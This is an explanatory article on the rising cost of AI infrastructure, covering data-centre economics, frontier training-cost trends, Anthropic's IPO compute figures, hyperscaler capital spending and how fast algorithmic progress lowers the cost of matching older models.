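# The rising cost of AI infrastructure and what it means for competition and safety

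## What does AI infrastructure consist of, and what do the cost figures measure?

AI infrastructure is the physical equipment companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence: specialised chips, the servers that hold them, the buildings and cooling systems around the servers, and the power supply. It provides computing capacity, or compute. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use compute to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. They also use it to run the finished model each time someone sends it a request, which is called inference.

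Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' expected AI capital expenditure for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets that last for years. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) totalled the computing contracts in the prospectus at roughly $800 billion. The two figures cannot be meaningfully compared or added, because the first is one year's spending on assets by several companies, and the second is about a decade of payments by one company, in part for the same chips and buildings.

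### Where a dollar goes

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. Most of that spending goes to other companies, because Anthropic owns very little hardware. Cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that Anthropic and OpenAI use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from the research organisation Epoch AI. The developers pay for reserved chip capacity, network bandwidth and storage rather than real estate, as Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* explains.

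A cloud company can build a data centre or rent one from a specialist that already has land, permits and a grid connection. It also pays for electricity, but its biggest bill is for servers full of AI chips. It buys the chips from Nvidia or another designer, or designs its own, as Google does with its TPUs and Amazon with Trainium.

The designers do not manufacture these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the parts to a handful of firms. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the logic wafers that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and feeds data to the logic very quickly. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage at any of these firms limits how many chips anyone downstream can buy, no matter how much they offer to pay.

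Some companies hold several roles in this chain. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that they and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it. Part of the dollar can therefore go to a rival that is also a shareholder.

### The price of a gigawatt

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw. A one-gigawatt site is very large, given that OpenAI's whole fleet came to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership.

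That 60% combines a one-off price with yearly bills. Epoch AI converts the one-off price into a yearly charge by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor. Like a mortgage payment, this charge stays constant and repays the price with interest over the asset's life. For an interest rate *r* and a life of *n* years, the factor is *r*(1+*r*)ⁿ / ((1+*r*)ⁿ − 1). Epoch uses 0.24 for servers and networking, which wear out or become outdated quickly, and 0.13 for the longer-lived building. Adding running costs gives a total of about $8.5 billion a year. These figures imply that the $38 billion splits into roughly $24 billion for servers and networking and $14 billion for everything else.

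Electricity costs roughly $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the annual total. Epoch assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use at 71% of capacity, and a 14% overhead for cooling and losses. Although electricity is a small part of the cost, access to power can still delay a project for years.

Epoch's estimate of annual cost depends most on how long the chips are assumed to stay useful. For the same site at the same purchase price, the estimate rises to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. This generation of chips is too new for anyone to have observed how long it stays useful.

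Other estimates per gigawatt differ, often because they count power differently. In its database of individual sites, Epoch AI found a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, since some of a facility's power never reaches a server. The Information cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for a figure as high as $50 billion. The $38 billion estimate is for a stylised American site that runs one type of Nvidia server on grid power, so the cost will differ for a developer that builds its own gas turbines or buys a newer chip.

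Memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, across the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The later figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if errors in the component prices all push it in the same direction, so the rise is more certain than its exact size. Newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the older H200. Memory is also in short supply, with all three makers effectively sold out.

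The 63% figure is memory's share of the cost of chip components, not of a whole data centre. Those components cost the four designers about $52 billion in total in 2025. Epoch AI's total excludes the designers' profit margin, networking, cooling, power equipment and buildings. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* includes an estimate from the brokerage Bernstein that only 3–4% of a data centre's capital cost goes to memory makers. The two percentages differ mostly because they are shares of different totals.

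### Four uses of compute

A completed data centre can do very different jobs, and only some of them have to do with building better models.

Much of the computing budget for AI research and development (R&D) goes to work that precedes the final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. Developers first test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share spent on final runs at three companies. It was 9.6% of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

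Such figures have wide margins because they depend on assumptions about chip speed and rental prices. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the number of arithmetic operations in a run (FLOP), divided it by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. Suppose a run needs 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia H800s, the chips they assumed. If the chips reach 25% of their theoretical speed and rent for $2 an hour, the run takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. Denain and Wu allowed for speeds from 15% to 35% and prices from $1.50 to $3, which puts the cost of the same run between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, and drops to about 12% without it. Still, all three companies spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs, and no plausible correction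 reverses that. A headline figure for the cost "to train" a model usually covers only the final run, which is the smaller part of the cost of developing it.

Inference is the use of compute that customers pay for. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic devoted a larger share to research. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use of Claude. The small remainder went to serving free users.

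Hyperscaler capex also pays for computing that has little to do with frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of the day, so treating it as the cost of frontier AI greatly overstates that cost. Meta runs large recommendation systems to choose posts and advertisements. Google runs similar systems and rents out about half of its machine-learning compute through its cloud business, though some of that half serves its own Gemini models to companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch's later median estimates for the five add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is 38% of the 16 million that were running if chips take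 three months to go from sale to operation, or roughly half of the 12 million or so that were running if they take six.

### One data centre in four sets of figures

Suppose a hyperscaler builds Epoch's one-gigawatt data centre and rents all of it to one developer for five years. For simplicity, assume the rent only covers the cost of the site. In the first year, the developer uses half the site for 90 days for a final training run.

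| Whose figure | What it is | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Capex | $38 billion | Building and equipping the site |
| Tenant | Compute commitment | $42.5 billion | Five years of rent, agreed in advance |
| Tenant | Yearly expense | $8.5 billion | One year of rent, running costs included |
| Analyst of the training run | Amortised cost | About $1 billion | Half the site for 90 days |

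The figures in the column overlap, so their $90 billion total counts some of the spending on a single data centre more than once. The commitment is the sum of five yearly expenses, the first of which includes the training run, and the rent mostly pays back the capex. The figures also depend on how long the chips last. If they last only three years, the same training run costs $1.6 billion instead of $1 billion, because the cost of the chips is spread over less time.

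Analysts can also calculate the cost in the last row in different ways, so careful estimates for the same training run can differ. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) offers three approaches to estimating a model's cost, one of which charges the final training run for a share of the hardware's purchase price. An earlier dataset, the 2024 AI Index, used cloud rental prices, which include the cloud provider's profit.

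Real arrangements have more parties. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy racks of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The racks are the company's asset and the lenders' collateral, and Anthropic owes five years of rent on them. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has a possible liability because it promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. The buildings that will house the racks have separate owners with their own debts.

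Commitments are the hardest of these figures to interpret because some contracts are much more binding than others. Anthropic's agreement with Google has a minimum of $114.5 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has a maximum of $120.5 billion, and from early 2027 either side can end it on 90 days' notice. Totals that combine the two kinds of commitment are a poor measure of debt. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares a MarketWatch total of up to $807 billion with an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion, of which about 80% is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. It warns against treating the two totals as interchangeable. Anthropic redacted its own total in the public filing.

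Timing also makes the cost figures harder to interpret. Anthropic books compute expenses only when the capacity becomes available, so it can have hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments and still report a half-year bill of under $9 billion. Axios notes that part of hyperscaler capex goes towards future capacity, so this year's spending is a poor guide to how much compute exists this year.

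### Fixed, sunk and marginal cost

Economists sort costs by how they behave, and three of their terms matter for how many companies can stay in this business.

A fixed cost does not vary with output. Developing a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a developer with more customers can recover that cost with less revenue from each one.

A sunk cost is money that a company cannot recover if it quits. Spending on a failed experiment is sunk, but a data centre can be rented to another company, at least while demand is strong. xAI, for example, built its Colossus 1 site for its own models and then agreed to lease all of it to Anthropic. Some AI spending is therefore more recoverable than it looks, although an owner who has to find a new tenant during a slump may recover very little.

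Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, in this case one more answer from a model. It is close to zero for ordinary software, but not for AI. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* said that ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much.

That is right over a year or two, but contracts make it less true in the short run. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays for it regardless of demand. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because demand surged and capacity did not rise to match. While a developer has idle chips, an extra answer costs it little more than electricity. Once the chips are fully used, the developer must either displace an experiment or rent more chips at short notice, at a higher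 price. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its cloud bills remain, so a fall in demand would sharply reduce its margins.

### Competition, safety and the open question

Market structure means how many firms sell in a market, how large they are relative to one another, and how hard it is for new firms to enter. In AI, it varies by layer. There can be few memory makers and many developers, or several developers who all rent from the same few cloud providers. Safety refers to the risk that AI systems cause serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they act in ways their developers did not intend. It also includes work to reduce that risk, such as testing before release, protection against theft, and outside supervision.

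Researchers can measure the cost trend fairly well from company filings, chip sales and power capacity. Uncertainty about how long chips last can throw an estimate off by about a factor of two, but costs are multiplying within a few years, so the trend is still clear. The effects on competition and safety are harder to establish, because people disagree about their direction, and a better estimate of what a gigawatt costs will not settle that. High fixed costs should leave room for only a few developers, but much of the money is spent finding out what works, and a follower may be able to skip a good part of that expense. Having few developers might reduce racing between them, or it might leave them accountable to nobody. Heavy financial commitments could make a company careful about its reputation or desperate for revenue.

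## How fast is the cost of frontier AI rising?

The cost of training a frontier model has grown two to four times each year for about a decade, depending on the models and years included. Developers' total compute bills are growing about as fast. Hyperscalers' capital spending, which started from a much larger base, is roughly doubling each year. The training figures are the least certain, because companies rarely publish what a single model cost.

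### The first long series

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates training costs for up to 45 models, each of which ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It summarises their paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, which calculates cost in three ways.

The main method calculates the cost of a training run as the value its hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. Chips lose value mostly because better ones come out, so the paper assumes that they lose about 28% a year, in line with how fast new chips improve. Suppose a developer buys $800 million of hardware, keeps it for a year and then trains a model on it for 90 days. The hardware is worth about $580 million when training starts. The paper's formula sets the cost of a full year of use at 32% of that, so the 90-day run costs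 about $46 million before electricity.

Those numbers are close to the paper's estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Its training run cost about $40 million, on hardware that cost about $800 million to buy. The $40 million better measures the resources used in training, while the $800 million better measures the capital needed before training could begin.

Measured this way, the cost of a frontier training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. A later version of *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* uses 41 models and gives the same growth rate. Excluding Google's TPUs changes the result more, raising the growth rate to 2.9 times a year. The paper has to estimate the price of these chips because Google doesn't sell them.

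The second method multiplies the chip-hours in a run by the cloud rental price of the chips. That price includes the cloud company's profit, and the resulting costs are about twice as high, but they grow at a similar rate of 2.6 times a year. This agreement is only partly reassuring because both methods start from the same chip-hours, so comparing them tests the prices but would miss an error in the chip-hours.

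The third method adds the cost of experiments and research staff, and Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Much of the staff cost was company shares, and excluding those shares, staff made up at most a third of the total. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, hardware costs over the whole development process rose from $4 million to $90 million, while the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284. The staff share of the cost stayed roughly the same, at least over those three years.

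According to the paper, its cost estimates for single models are accurate only to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. The growth rate is more certain, because an error that inflates every model's cost by the same proportion doesn't affect it.

### Has the billion-dollar training run arrived?

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest training runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. A cost of $40 million in March 2023, growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, would reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. The ends of their confidence interval for the growth rate give a wide range, from about $560 million to $2.9 billion.

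GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, can be used to check the 2024 trend. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges imply a cost of roughly $400 million. That is close to the 2024 trend, which would have predicted around $440 million at rental prices, or about $220 million in amortised cost.

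OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although it had used around 100 times more for each earlier whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary, because OpenAI's supply of compute was growing relative to the size of its training runs.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 budgets are large enough for a billion-dollar training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half goes to R&D, as in 2025, and a tenth of that to final training runs, as in 2024, OpenAI would spend $2.5 billion on final runs. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use of Claude in the first half of 2026. If 10–20% of that went to final runs, they would have cost between $600 million and $1.2 billion in six months. But both companies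 release several models a year, and nobody outside them knows how evenly they divide the money among those models.

There is enough hardware too. At $2 an hour each, a billion dollars rents about 230,000 H100s for 90 days. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026.

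At least one developer has probably spent a billion dollars on a single training run at rental prices, or soon will. The original forecast was for amortised cost, which is about half the rental cost, so a run would have to cost around $2 billion at rental prices to meet it. That is plausible for late 2026, but no company has confirmed a run of that size.

Cottier and colleagues also forecast electricity use, which is easier to check because large data centres are hard to hide. Google's Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts for training in 2023, and they said a naive extrapolation implied gigawatt-scale AI supercomputers by 2029. The largest AI data centres were already approaching a gigawatt in 2026. A site of that size may do many jobs besides training one model, but data centres are clearly nearing that size earlier than forecast.

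### Faster growth since 2020

Epoch AI's current estimates of growth are higher than those in the 2024 study. According to its dashboard, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips, adjusted for inflation, has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023.

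These three rates should be consistent, because the cost of a run is the amount of compute divided by how much compute a dollar buys. If compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, cost grows by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4 times, which is very close to 3.5. The periods differ, since the compute trend begins in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. But using the 2024 study's older estimate of chip progress, about 1.38 times a year, gives 3.6, so the 3.5 figure doesn't depend much on which hardware trend is right.

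The check works less well for any single year because chip performance per dollar improves unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A developer that trained a model in early 2024 therefore got almost no benefit from cheaper computing.

Over four years, costs rise about 33-fold if they grow 2.4 times a year and 150-fold if they grow 3.5 times a year. Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from the choice of models. The 2024 study covers AI of all kinds since 2016, including game-playing systems, while Epoch AI's compute trend covers only language models since 2020, when companies began investing heavily in them. Google's chips account for some of the rest, since the 2024 study finds a rate of 2.9 without them. For the language models that now dominate the industry, about 3.5 is the better estimate of recent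 growth. It is a weaker guide to the future, because GPT-5 showed that a developer can limit training compute for a generation and still release a flagship model.

### What the final run leaves out

All of these growth rates describe final training runs, which took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

That percentage rests on some guesswork. Press reports said that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute that it was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. Without the doubling, the total is $4 billion and final runs account for 12% of it. The reports came from documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last months of the year were projections. Errors of this size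 don't change the conclusion that most of the money was spent on things other than final runs.

The 2024 study's third method, which was meant to capture the full cost of development, assumes that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. But the shares that Denain and Wu found imply that R&D compute cost about 4 times as much as final runs at MiniMax, 8 times at Z.ai and 10 times at OpenAI. These ratios aren't entirely comparable with the study's, because a company's R&D budget also covers research for future models, and because experiments use chips less efficiently than a big training run and so cost more per operation. Even so, the study's development costs for models like GPT-4 look more like minimums than central estimates.

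Epoch AI has also broken down total spending at three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the two Chinese companies.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
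| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

R&D compute was the largest expense at all three companies, although Anthropic spent about 30 times as much in total as MiniMax did over a somewhat longer period. Each company spent more on R&D compute than on all its staff. Z.ai spent almost seven times its revenue on R&D compute and very little on serving customers.

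Anthropic's prospectus later made it possible to check the press-based column. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a Reuters report, gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025 and $12.65 billion for total operating expenses. The press-based estimate of compute, $6.8 billion, was only 7% too low. The estimate of total expenses was 23% too low, probably in part because Epoch AI derived it from a measure of losses that leaves out depreciation. Compute was therefore still most of Anthropic's expenses, but 58% rather than 70%.

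### Whole-company compute bills

Measuring a company's total compute spending avoids having to decide which experiments belong to which model. But the total includes inference, so it can rise just because the company has more customers.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that this spending has grown fourfold a year. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

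| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | – |
| 2024 | About $2.4 billion | About $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $7.3 billion | About $17 billion |
| 2026 | About $18.8 billion in nine months | About $50 billion planned |

Several of these entries are calculated from other figures. Anthropic's 2024 figure is based on the statement that its spending tripled in 2025. OpenAI's 2025 figure is a third of its planned spending for 2026, and its 2024 figure is the sum of $5 billion for R&D and $1.8 billion for inference.

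Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the $8.95 billion from the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure. Anthropic spent more in that quarter than in the previous six months. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be almost $29 billion, or 3.9 times the 2025 total.

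Some of that jump reflects higher prices. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains that customers wanted more computing than Anthropic had reserved, so the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual rates. Its computing power therefore grew less than its bill did.

But most of the growth came from training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware's minimum estimate for these costs rose almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $1.20 billion to $5.93 billion, while the cost of serving paying customers rose 2.3 times, from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion. Internal use includes Anthropic's engineers writing code with Claude, so not all of the increase went into new models. Still, the company clearly put most of its extra computing into R&D while customers were asking for more than it could supply.

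Anthropic's and OpenAI's bills are not quite comparable, because the two developers have had different arrangements for selling access to their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic books all of the revenue from those sales and pays for the computing, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the computing. OpenAI's bill therefore leaves out some inference that Anthropic's would include. This could also distort the growth rates if the share of sales through cloud companies has changed.

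Both bills have grown about as fast as the cost of a final training run, as one would expect if developers keep spending a fairly steady fraction of their budgets on final runs. This doesn't prove that they do, because spending on inference and experiments could have grown at different rates that happened to balance out.

### Hyperscaler capital expenditure

The companies that build the data centres are increasing their spending more slowly than the developers that rent them. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives figures from the research firm TrendForce for nine cloud companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Their combined capital spending rises 106% to $957 billion in 2026, which implies about $465 billion in 2025. TrendForce forecasts that it will rise another 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion.

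The five American companies spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Barron's analysis published by Mint, and analysts expected them to spend $469 billion more in the second half. That makes about $800 billion for the year, up from the nearly $700 billion that Axios reported in April. The same analysts expected more than $1 trillion in 2027.

Analysts' record suggests that even their current forecasts may be too low. Barron's found that the average forecast for the five companies' capex in the 2027 financial year had risen by 183% since analysts first published one, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. The forecast for Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. Goldman Sachs calls the consensus for 2027 "likely too conservative". But analysts who have underestimated spending for years can still overestimate it in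 the year it turns down, and revisions made during a boom are of little use in predicting when it will end.

Chip sales provide a separate check on the trend since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Each dollar bought 1.49 times as much performance as it had a year earlier, so spending on the chips must have grown about 1.7-fold a year. This is somewhat slower than the 2026 rise in capex, which pays for much besides AI chips.

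OpenAI and Anthropic can keep tripling or quadrupling their spending while capex doubles only if they take a larger share of the world's data centres each year. They have room to do this for now, because frontier developers probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Once they use most of it, their spending can grow only about as fast as the supply, unless prices rise. Epoch AI argues that faster growth in compute production would require dramatic economic changes, because AI capex is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Investors might also be unwilling to pay for it.

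### How reliable are the figures?

The best evidence comes from audited accounts, followed by companies' statements about their own plans and press reports of internal documents. The worst comes from calculations about models whose developers have disclosed almost nothing.

| Kind of evidence | Example | How far off it can be |
|---|---|---|
| Audited annual accounts | Anthropic's $7.33 billion compute bill for 2025 | Very little, for the company as a whole |
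| Company plans | Alphabet's capex guidance for 2026 | Its upper limit rose 8%, from $190 billion to $205 billion |
| Press reports of internal figures | Anthropic's 2025 spending | 7% too low for compute, 23% too low for all expenses |
| Estimates for single training runs | GPT-4 at $40 million | A factor of three to five |

US rules require a prospectus to include audited accounts for full years but allow unaudited quarterly figures, including the $9.8 billion quarter behind Anthropic's latest growth rate. OpenAI has no public accounts, so the estimate that its compute bill is growing about threefold a year is based on press reports and its own spending plan. The evidence that both companies' compute bills are growing very fast is therefore stronger than the evidence that Anthropic's is growing faster.

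The most reliable figures are also the ones that group the most spending together. An auditor can confirm what Anthropic paid for compute in 2025, but the accounts don't divide that sum between models. Anthropic describes its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Estimates of a single model's cost therefore have to rely on the weakest kind of evidence.

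The training costs of the closed models of 2026 remain unknown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and outsiders cannot say whether its final run cost $100 million or $2 billion. Even a thorough investigation can leave the cost of a model uncertain. Epoch AI had satellite images of the Arizona data centre where OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5, and a fair idea of the dates. Yet combining all of Epoch's low assumptions gives a cost of about $130 million, and combining all of its high ones gives $1.2 billion.

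Newer training methods make costs even harder to estimate. Developers now put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. For OpenAI's reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025, Epoch AI could only estimate that this extra training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. Denain and Wu assumed that reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently than ordinary training, so each operation costs more. If reinforcement learning's share of training has grown, a cost trend calculated only from the number of operations will be too low.

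What counts toward a model's cost can also be unclear, because a company can build several releases on one expensive base model. Assigning the base model's full cost to the first release makes the later ones look nearly free, while assigning it to every release counts the same money repeatedly. Denain and Wu counted each base model once, which works for a company's yearly total but leaves the cost of any one release undefined.

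Even less is known about Google and Meta, whose AI labs share computing with the rest of the company. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could have had more computing than OpenAI or considerably less. Google reports capex for the whole company, so outsiders cannot tell how much the lab costs to run or whether its spending is rising as fast as its rivals'.

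## Why does matching an older model get cheaper while the frontier gets dearer?

Matching an older model gets cheaper because the required capability is fixed while chips and methods improve. Frontier developers benefit from the same improvements, but they use them to build more capable models and also spend more.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. To estimate progress in algorithms, it models capability as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the compute used in training, *k* measures how much extra compute raises capability, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. Because of the logarithm, each equal step up the scale multiplies the compute required by the same factor, such as ten, if *b* stays fixed. When *b* rises, a developer aiming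 for a fixed *C* can use less compute. A developer at the frontier needs more, because it wants *C* to rise faster than better algorithms alone would raise it.

### Chips, algorithms and imitation

The yearly 1.49-fold gain in chip performance per dollar may understate how fast chips are improving at running finished models, because that also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

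Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a model needs to reach a given performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an early example in which new methods cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier, by 97.7%, or about 43-fold, between 2012 and 2019. Gains in chips and algorithms multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes. If chips become twice as good and algorithms three times as good, reaching the same performance costs a sixth as much.

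The algorithmic gain depends on the size of the training run. One earlier estimate put it at 22,000-fold over a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ operations it could be only 20-fold, less than chips improved over the same period. At larger scales, most of the improvement came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Commercial developers train at scales many millions of times larger than those tiny runs, so the low figure matters mainly as a reason for caution about estimates based on small experiments.

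A follower can also learn from the leader. Some of this costs almost nothing, such as reading published methods or knowing that something can be done. In distillation, the follower trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that once a frontier model can write out good reasoning, developers can train smaller, cheaper models to imitate it. But heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Distillation also requires someone to have paid for the stronger model and to let others use it. Developers can withdraw that access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude.

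### How fast do algorithms improve?

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months, or falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. It used language models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the main phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The estimate is very uncertain. Pooling the paper's ten best statistical models gave a 95% interval for the halving time of 1.5 to 17.6 months, which is equivalent to a fall by a factor of between 256 and 1.6 a year.

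Ho and colleagues get higher estimates from the capability scale, though they call these broadly consistent with earlier work. The weak point of their main method is *k*. If extra compute adds little capability, then any given improvement in algorithms is equivalent to an enormous increase in compute, and the estimated rate becomes very high. They had to estimate *k* from just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. In an appendix, they tried a more direct method, tracking the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability. This gave rates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but they considered it less reliable.

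*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, mainly uses the direct method. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it fits a line through the models that had set a new low for compute. The median of those lines implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average implies about 60-fold. The author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

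A critic in the comments attributed the high numbers to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, but withdrew the point after the author reran the analysis without them and got estimates of 16 and 44. Other objections held up better. Developers increasingly tune models to well-known benchmarks. Newer models also reason at length before answering, so part of the saving in training compute is offset by the extra compute needed to run them. The separate lines are also inconsistent, with annual rates ranging from 2 to about 30,000.

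The steepest line covers only seven months. The three lines that cover more than two years show rates between 9 and 16 times a year. Some of these rates are probably still too high, because their lines start from GPT-4 at scores that weaker, cheaper models may have reached earlier. The line that starts at a score GPT-4 was probably the first to reach shows a rate of 8.6 times a year.

The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. The figure of 3 excludes distillation and all training after pre-training, while the catch-up figures include everything a follower can use, which is what matters to a company deciding whether to compete. For a follower with access to a leader's methods and outputs, a rate near 10 fits the evidence better than 3 or 60. The author and the critic also ended up close to this rate. When asked how much less compute the same score would take a year later,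 one said 20 times less and the other said about 13.

### A billion-dollar model, two years on

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and chips by a factor of 1.49, the cost of matching that model falls by a factor of 4.47 each year, to $224 million after one year and $50 million after two. If the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, it reaches about $12 billion over the same two years.

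| Algorithmic progress per year | Cost of matching after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (better chips only) | $671 million | $450 million |
| 3 times | $224 million | $50 million |
| 6 times | $112 million | $12.5 million |
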